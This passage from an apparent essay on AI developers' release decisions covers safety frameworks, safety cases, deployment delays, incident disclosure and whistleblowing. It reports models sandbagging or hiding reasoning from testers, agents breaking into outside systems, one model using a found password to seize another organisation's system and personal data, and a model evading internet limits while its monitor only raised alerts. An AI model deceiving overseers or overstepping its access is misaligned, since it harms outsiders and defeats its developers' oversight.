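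Many large developers have written rules for this decision in a safety framework. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's, from December 2023. Testers examined a model's abilities in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting on its own. They rated the risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the highest of the four ratings determined what OpenAI could do with the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the second version, in which OpenAI promises not to release a model with High abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

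METR compared the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Half of the companies had set conditions for halting both release and development:

| What the company had set conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Release and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Release only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

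The companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did two months later. Some legal duties now support the rules. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, so they have to think about the next danger in advance.

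A framework applies to all of a company's models. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write them. For a trial of the example model at a few medical institutes, a safety case might go:

1. The model can reach only copies of patient records, so it can't delete the originals.
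2. It has no internet connection, so it can't get into Ms Smith's server.
3. A doctor checks every result before anyone uses it to treat a patient.
4. So even if the model oversteps in 2% of long tasks, an overstep is very unlikely to cause serious harm.

A critic can test each step, for instance by trying to reach the internet from the model's computer. The argument would still work if the true rate of oversteps were 5%. But it wouldn't justify a public release, because ordinary users would connect the model to the internet and give it their original files.

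### What tests can and can't show

Most safety cases for frontier models depend partly on tests, but Häggström thinks these tests don't work. The most obvious of his three reasons is that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. He notes that people kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after release.

Developers respond by testing at several stages and trying to draw out everything a model can do. METR found that nine of the 12 companies say when or how often they test, and that seven intend to avoid underestimating a model's abilities. This helps, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because companies still can't test every situation. Leaders can do more by limiting the situations a model faces. If the example model were used only at a few institutes, with no internet connection, it would face a much narrower range of tasks than it would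 in public, so its developer would learn more from the same tests.

Häggström next objects that a model may deceive its testers. It might notice it is being tested and behave well, or pretend to be less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. The test results are then trustworthy only if the model is, which is what the tests were supposed to establish. Häggström points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging as something the company was still studying, and he reads this as close to an admission that its tests don't work.

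According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. Developers use this reasoning to check what a model is doing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before Anthropic adopts an important new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make a model harder to monitor. This is sensible, but the company still has to judge how much of the reasoning it reads is honest.

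Deception mainly undermines reassuring test results. If a model breaks into a server during a test, its developer has learned that it can, so Häggström goes too far when he says that possible deception makes testing strictly speaking useless. A safety case can also rely on measures that would work against a dishonest model. The example model can't delete records it has no access to, however well it hides its intentions.

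His third objection is that testing a model already means using it. A model that was dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate its testers, and nobody could rule this out before the tests began. OpenAI's rule about safeguards during development and Anthropic's highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models partly address this objection. Developers can also test a model at intervals during training, when it is less capable, and add protections before continuing. Leaders can limit the risk of the first test in these ways, but they can't remove it, as OpenAI's tests in July showed.

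### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows that a company can be careful about one danger and less careful about another. OpenAI had found the model was extremely good at hacking, so it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test more. It then rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

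This was a reasonable way to handle a danger OpenAI had measured. Defenders could start using the model's hacking abilities, most criminals couldn't, and other customers got a useful model without them. Withholding the whole model would have denied people benefits unrelated to hacking.

The danger that Astra might pursue aims of its own was harder to measure. An 80,000 Hours episode says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The episode argues that companies can't slow down by themselves, so it isn't a neutral account. If it is accurate, though, the decision depended on who had the burden of proof. The testers hadn't shown that Astra was unsafe, so a company that waits for proof of danger would release it. A company that accepts the duty to show safety would need another argument for release, such as that its restrictions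 could contain the model even if it was only pretending to behave.

Leaders making such an argument don't have to offer certainty, but they should explain how much risk they think remains, why they accept it, and what they would do if they were wrong.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Leaders should decide, before they know the results, what would make them stop. After a company has spent heavily on a model and announced a launch date, everyone involved has a reason to interpret a bad result favorably.

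Suppose the developer of the example model makes the week-long fix and decides to release the model only if it completes 600 varied long tasks without an overstep. A model that still overstepped in 0.5% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of passing. But if the developer repeated the test ten times with new tasks and counted only the best result, the chance would rise to about 40%.

The rule should also account for the possibility that the model is good. A model that overstepped in only 0.1% of tasks would fail the 600-task test about 45% of the time, and patients would wait for no good reason. A longer test would serve both groups better. With 2,000 tasks and up to four oversteps allowed, the worse model would pass only about 3% of the time and the better one about 95%. Leaders should set the test length and passing mark together, and decide when they will review a delay.

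AI companies have usually slowed down without such rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns of that summer were a good first step. But he also wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and serious preventative controls, which he said still seemed to be missing. Inc. Russia reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wants the largest developers to agree in advance on a level of ability beyond which further progress would require additional safety guarantees.

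A fixed threshold for deployment may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that can never change its rules may have to withhold a harmless model. Leaders should be able to revise a rule, but they should publish the change and the reason for it, preferably before they know which models the new rule would allow.

### Protecting people who can stop a release

A stopping rule is useless if nobody dares to apply it. Boisjoly understood the danger to Challenger but couldn't stop the launch, and the officials who could stop it never heard his argument. Leaders should give someone like the head of safety the power to halt a launch, direct access to the board, and pay that doesn't depend on launching. A chief executive who overrules her should have to give the board written reasons. The board should also hear from people who think a delay has gone on too long.

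KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The example model has a similar fault, so the case is a useful precedent for withholding a capable model that doesn't stay within its instructions.

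Inc. Russia reports that on 18 November OpenAI described the model's release as delayed because developers needed more time to bring it up to internal safety standards. thezvi was already expecting a version called 6.2 Astra. If OpenAI releases a repaired version, it will owe the public evidence beyond a new version number that the behaviour has changed.

Until then, outsiders depend on how OpenAI uses the model internally. The company has introduced Control Room, a system for tracking the computing jobs that its models run and quickly stopping dangerous ones. The system meets a need that became obvious in July, but its value depends on whether the people monitoring the jobs may stop one without first asking someone whose deadline depends on it.

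One good decision doesn't show that staff can always speak safely. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several employees at frontier companies fear their executives no longer grasp how severe the risks are and will put profit first. It also mentions a former OpenAI safety employee who considers the company's safety culture broken. He wants the industry to rely on experts from aviation and nuclear engineering, who design systems so that no single mistake can cause a disaster.

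### Accepting the cost

A company that is careful only when caution doesn't hurt its business acts just as a profit-seeking company would. Leaders who accept the responsibility view must therefore be willing to lose money or time, whether by delaying a dangerous model or by supplying a beneficial one at a loss.

Anthropic announced such a sacrifice on 30 November 2026, saying it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training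 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic has given a fairly full account of how it is using the time. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, or about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, including some senior technical leaders. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that AI was uncovering similar numbers across the industry. If so, developers have been training powerful models on systems with many weaknesses, which is a good reason for the delay but also a concern about earlier models.

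Anthropic has been less clear about what result would end the delay. It hasn't tied the January start date to a published measure of security or alignment, so outsiders can't predict whether the delay will end on time.

The delay also sets Anthropic back less than a complete stop would. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei added in a note to his essay that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. If that work recovered two weeks, for example, the next model would arrive about a month late rather than six weeks late. The delay is still real, because small experiments are less dangerous than training a frontier model, and some of them may improve safety.

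METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a one-month delay gives up about as much progress as a two-month delay would have then. The faster pace also gives safety researchers more to keep up with.

Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work may start sooner.

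The sharpest criticism comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches. It objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. It makes the same complaint about the 14 days, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that Anthropic kept updating its top models while Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

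A company can consistently release one model while delaying another if it can show that the first is safe enough. The release makes the delay a smaller financial sacrifice, because customers still have something new to buy. By Amodei's account, Anthropic gave up more earlier. Tech Trenches quotes his October claim that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

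The delay was also partly known before November. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company's October filing for investors described a postponement of more than a month to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. That reason is partly commercial, since a thief would take Anthropic's most valuable asset, and partly about safety, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

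Mowshowitz took the same filing to mean that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The six-week delay goes somewhat further, because Anthropic didn't make it conditional on what its rivals did. Overall, Mowshowitz judges in thezvi that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this significantly hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

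### After release

Once people are using a model, leaders have to watch what it does and be ready to limit or withdraw it. They have to plan for this before the launch, as the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that copies still circulate widely.

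Leaders who publish open weights need stronger evidence of safety beforehand because they can't correct a mistake later. Transformer criticised the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025 with a document that didn't mention any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, and Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. If that's right, the release may have done more good than harm, but DeepSeek's leaders still owed the public some evidence of safety before releasing it.

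When a model harms or endangers outsiders, leaders should tell them promptly. After a model enters a company's server, the company can change its passwords and warn its customers, but only if it knows about the intrusion. It may also be unable to find out who was responsible. KTVU describes attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The research organisation Transluce couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, even though the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. A developer can search its own records, so it is much better placed to identify its agents' victims.

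Google's leaders did badly on this duty. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Four months is a long time to leave the public unaware, and the newspaper's inquiry makes it doubtful that Google would have disclosed the break-ins by then on its own.

Anthropic's record is better but mixed. In July, it announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. The wider public learned of further failures from its October filing, which was written for investors. NDTV reports that these failures involved four models, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one case, a model trying to complete an impossible task found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system, changed its settings and accessed someone's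 personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. It also suspended some tests and paused its riskier training environments.

If people have suffered a loss, a developer should make up for it as well as tell them. The developer of the example model should restore Ms Smith's orders or pay for them, and find out how the model reached her server. It should also correct mistakes of excessive caution. If it discovers that a delay is protecting nobody, it should end the delay and admit the mistake to the patients who waited.

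### Telling a commitment from publicity

A company can benefit from appearing responsible, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious. In October 2025, David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to get rules that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed and thought that Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

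Outsiders can't directly observe whether executives are sincere, and they mostly don't need to. Sincere executives may still break a promise under pressure, and fear of embarrassment may be enough to make a cynical one keep it. A company's past conduct when acting responsibly required a sacrifice is better evidence of how it will act next time.

A costly decision is evidence of commitment when the company would otherwise have chosen differently. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly strong evidence, because the company had a product to sell and didn't sell it. Anthropic's delay is somewhat weaker evidence, because nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, though its statement to investors helps. Neither case proves that the company would accept a much larger loss. Companies also shouldn't automatically get credit for withholding a model, since they can attract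 attention by calling it too dangerous to release. If the model could help patients safely, offering it to poor hospitals at a loss would be a better sign of commitment than withholding it.

Outsiders learn the most from a company's rules when those rules become inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety system before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before it had fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise and that it had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds. But it hadn't published the detailed warning signs it originally promised. It has since also dropped its pledge to pause.

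OpenAI gave itself more room from the start. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. A company that makes few promises will also break few, so this test shouldn't favour vague commitments. In METR's comparison, xAI had no condition for halting development, and DeepSeek wasn't among the 12 companies with a published framework, so neither should be rated above Anthropic for having no such promise to break.

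Outside access makes it harder for a company to choose which facts people see. Anthropic let METR work inside the company from August to October 2026, but Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI could likewise remove material from METR's report on the July incident. DeepSeek gives outsiders access that neither company offers, because anyone can study its published weights, but it disclosed nothing about its testing.

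Companies' own risk reports are useful if they contain unwelcome facts. Mowshowitz finds that reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often reveal facts that embarrass the company. That counts in their favour, since a report written only for publicity would leave those facts out. He worries that any developer, including these three, xAI and Meta, could satisfy the formal requirements without being candid. He adds that Anthropic has written one framework to comply with California's law and another that it actually follows.

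It also matters who discovers a mistake. Anthropic found the three break-ins it announced in July by searching its own records. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Google made its disclosure after a newspaper asked questions. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration during tests by an outside firm, Irregular. That explanation may well be correct, but Meta's leaders are still responsible for how they choose and supervise the firms that test their models.

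A company that wants outsiders to believe in its restraint can make that restraint easier to check. Anthropic could publish the security and alignment standards it wants to meet before pretraining begins, and let an outside evaluator confirm whether it has met them. If it missed one and waited until February, the wait would be much better evidence of its commitment than the original announcement was. If it met them all and started on time, nobody could fairly accuse it of cutting the delay short.

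## What the commitment asks of staff

Staff can rarely order a launch or stop one, but a launch depends on their work, and some of them see the test results first. An employee may think her company is about to act wrongly, either by releasing a dangerous model or by shelving one that patients need. She can do her own work carefully, object inside the company, refuse a task, act with colleagues, warn the public, or resign. These options are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, though a researcher with other job offers may find resigning easier than a long dispute with his manager.

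Suppose an evaluator gives the example model 1,000 long tasks and counts 50 oversteps. Her manager blames 30 of them on unclear instructions from the testers, so the company tells hospitals the rate is 2%. She thinks most of the 30 were real. If they all were, the rate is 5%, and a million long tasks a month would produce about 50,000 oversteps instead of 20,000.

### Careful work and objection

The evaluator should first record what she saw, including the 30 disputed cases and her manager's reasons for leaving them out. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, expects this of its members. Its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) tells them to evaluate systems thoroughly, analyse the risks, and take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often while people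 use it, or not deploy it.

Members must also report signs of risks that might cause harm, and the Code says they may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reports can do harm. Members should keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the Code itself. The Code also obliges members to use their skills for the benefit of society, so an engineer could appeal to it if her company withheld a useful model for a bad reason. The ACM can expel a member who violates the Code, but it can't bar anyone from working in AI the way a medical board can bar a doctor from practising.

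If her manager won't change the figure, the evaluator should object in writing to the head of safety. She could ask for someone who didn't run the tests to classify the 30 cases, which would take perhaps a day and might show that she is wrong. If the reviewer finds that only five of the 30 were real oversteps, the rate is 2.5%, and the company has a small correction to make.

### How the threat to leave supports an objection

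The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why organisations respond to some complaints and ignore others. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who might leave. Loyalty leads people to complain rather than leave at the first disappointment, but managers can safely ignore someone who would never leave.

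The week-long fix for the example model would cost the developer $5 million in sales. Suppose that replacing the evaluator would delay the launch by six weeks, at a cost of $30 million. If her managers think there is a one-in-five chance that she will quit unless they make the fix, refusing would cost them $6 million on average, which is more than the fix would cost, so they should make it. An engineer the company could replace in a day would not have this leverage alone.

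Resignations can also reduce dissent inside a company. Hirschman pointed out that when a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality may be the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. Similarly, if the three most worried evaluators in a team of ten resign over one bad launch, there may be nobody left to object to the next one. The three who left also can no longer influence the company by threatening to resign.

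### Refusing a task and acting with colleagues

The evaluator can refuse to sign a report that gives the 2% without mentioning the disputed cases, and still keep testing the model. Her manager may find someone else to sign, but that person will probably wonder why she wouldn't. Refusing work that protects people is harder to justify. An engineer who won't work on the fix because he opposes the launch may only make the launch more dangerous. An engineer who thinks his company is too cautious can refuse to write a report that exaggerates the risk, but he shouldn't leak the model's weights, because he would be making an irreversible decision for everyone.

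Employees who are easy to replace one at a time have much more power together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* recounts that Altman returned after four days, following the letter and a backlash from Microsoft, which then owned a large stake in the company. The staff overruled directors whose job was to put the public good before profit, so collective action by employees doesn't always favour caution.

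The largest collective action of 2026, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, favoured caution. It had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared in July and later reached 1,386. The signers worked across the leading companies and included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). They asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, not for an immediate halt. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated what their models had done, partly in response to such concerns. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

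A letter signed by staff at several rival companies has an advantage over a complaint inside one, because it shows each company that many of its rivals' staff want restraint. That gives some assurance to a developer that would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same. The assurance is weak, though, because the signers don't control their companies' release dates.

### When an employee may warn the public, and when she must

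The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard account of whistleblowing in *Business Ethics* (1982). He set five conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern.
3. If that achieved nothing, she has tried every other route inside the company, usually as far as the board.
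4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

She may go public if the first three conditions hold, and she must if all five do. De George applied this reasoning to the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought Ford's engineers had to tell their managers about the danger but had no duty to tell the public.

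The evaluator may not yet meet the first condition. Most of the extra oversteps would be a nuisance, but patients could be seriously harmed if hospitals rely on the 2% figure when they decide how closely to supervise the model. She has told her manager but not the board, so on De George's account she should go to the board before going public. That seems too slow if a hospital is going to connect the model to its records tomorrow, and in that case she could reasonably skip some steps. Her test logs might convince an impartial observer, but she can only guess whether going public would work.

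Michael Davis criticised De George's account of whistleblowing in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). If whistleblowing is meant to prevent harm, it is hard to explain why we admire Roger Boisjoly for testifying about the Challenger launch after the seven astronauts had died. The account also treats the whistleblower like a passer-by who could help with little sacrifice, although she is usually an insider who suffers heavily for speaking out.

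Davis based his alternative on complicity. In his account, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She speaks mainly to stop taking part in the wrong, so her duty doesn't depend on whether speaking will prevent harm.

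The company's 2% figure comes from the evaluator's own tests. If the company is deceiving hospitals with it, her work is helping to deceive them, and Davis would require her to reveal this even if every hospital would buy the model anyway. But if a reviewer finds that the testers' instructions really were unclear, there is no deception and she has no duty to reveal anything. If the company corrects its report after she complains to the head of safety, her work no longer contributes to a wrong, and she needn't take the complaint any further.

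The two accounts differ most about people who did none of the work. Imagine that an accountant at the company finds the original count in a shared folder. Under Davis's theory he has little obligation, because his work has almost nothing to do with the deception. De George would apply the same five conditions to him as to the evaluator. De George's approach seems better when the danger is grave, since it would be odd if the accountant could ignore a threat to many lives because he only handled invoices.

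De George's fifth condition has the strange result, though, that staff have less of a duty to criticise a company the less it cares about criticism. It makes sense to use Davis's account for a person's own work and De George's for what that person knows about other people's work. The evaluator has to correct her own number even if the correction does no good, while the accountant's duty depends on how much good he could do.

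Either of them could start by telling the hospitals rather than a newspaper. The figure misleads the hospitals, so telling them would end the deception while revealing the least. A regulator or an outside evaluator might also be able to check the logs without publishing trade secrets.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" and his remark that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't explain exactly why he was leaving or ask the company to do anything specific, so outsiders had little to act on.

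Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan for advertising in ChatGPT, to which she objected in a New York Times essay, according to Scripps News. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and she thought an advertising business built on those conversations would give OpenAI reasons to manipulate people. Her objection was to something the company could change and outsiders could watch for. OpenAI didn't answer Scripps News' request for comment.

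Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching the first stage of model training, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he left the industry altogether. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared it would.

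Two Anthropic researchers who kept their jobs publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, agreed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. But he also thought the company was trying its best, a kinder verdict than Coxon's. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of models, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

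Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself, and Hubinger gave the 10% as a personal estimate, but 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026) reported the figure as Anthropic's. Employees who speak publicly can't count on people to separate their opinions from their employer's.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls these warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", and mentions critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their value. Fortune (2026) complains that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The complaint is fair, because a forecast of extinction isn't the kind of documented evidence De George had in mind. But Coxon also made an easier-to-check claim about what the people building AI believe, and two of them confirmed it under their own names.

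Amodei published his call for slower development four days after Coxon resigned, but the timing doesn't show that the resignation caused it. Staff had been asking for a slower pace since July, and OpenAI's leaders had voiced similar fears a few days before Coxon did. Coxon's effect on other employees is clearer. The Irish Times reports that he inspired some of them, including Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who both spoke publicly that week. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

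David Robinson, who called OpenAI's safety culture broken, had resigned from the company by early October. He had more direct experience of releases than the others. 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ* reports that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He thought his colleagues were capable and tried to make good decisions, but were always rushing to the next launch. He described a model in training that got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system should have stopped the model automatically, but it only alerted staff.

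Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's argument that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He wanted slower planning and safeguards like those of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. Robinson had made a similar complaint six weeks earlier, but the newspaper doesn't report that his essay led to the lawsuit. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

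### Staying or leaving

An employee who stays can do some good that an outsider can't. If the evaluator catches nine out of ten serious faults and her likely replacement would catch seven, then by staying she stops two more out of every ten from getting past the tests. She also hears about problems early and can object before a launch. Mishkin advised people who kept their jobs to ask how to use their "leverage in staying".

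This argument works less well for a researcher like Coxon. His skill made models more capable, which gave the evaluators more to catch. He could still justify staying if he believed in Anthropic's Race to the Top, but then he needed evidence that the company was making its rivals more careful.

Even safety work can involve complicity. A well-written safety report may make a rushed launch look more careful than it was, and its writer has then helped to reassure the public. Robinson's experience suggests that a company can employ many careful people without giving them time to work carefully. If the evaluator's managers use her name to defend a figure she thinks is false, her presence may do more harm than her tests prevent.

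People are also good at persuading themselves to stay. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Hirschman also observed that the worse an organisation becomes, the more its critics may feel they must stay to prevent something worse. An evaluator who reasons this way will keep putting off leaving.

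Pay in shares makes it easier for staff to believe that they do more good by staying. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon says he left two months short of that. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest, but he would lose money if their value fell. An employee who would lose $2 million in shares by resigning has a financial incentive to conclude that she does more good inside. She could still be right, but to guard against the bias, she could write down now what would make her leave, such as a second false figure in a public report, and show it to a friend who owns no shares.

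Leaving can also be tempting, because a dramatic resignation can bring attention and a clear conscience even if it makes the people who might suffer from the model no safer. The evaluator should probably stay while she can point to faults the company corrected because of her. If the company keeps overruling her and using her work to reassure hospitals, she should leave and explain why as specifically as the law allows.

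### What protects a person who speaks

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put shares worth nearly $2 million at risk. The company backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such promises where they concerned risks, to create anonymous ways of reporting to boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that existing law was little help because it mostly protected people who reported lawbreaking, and the risks these employees feared weren't illegal.

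California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Unless the employee is reporting a breach of SB 53 itself, the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The evaluator's 30 disputed oversteps fall far below that threshold. If the company's figure amounts to fraud against hospitals, she might be better protected by an older California law, which covers workers who report suspected crimes and other violations to the authorities. Neither law straightforwardly protects a post on social media.

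There is still no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. The bill would protect current and former staff and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

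Another federal bill could weaken state protection. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act package would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal rules.

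Workers in the European Union have broader protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. A worker can report inside the company or to an authority, and may go public if they fail to act or if the public is in imminent danger. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove it had another reason. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so it may not cover a danger that the AI Act doesn't forbid. It would also probably do little for an evaluator in San Francisco.

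The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the reason he was given was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

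OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It mentioned a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but gave no details. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, since a leak could help someone steal a model.

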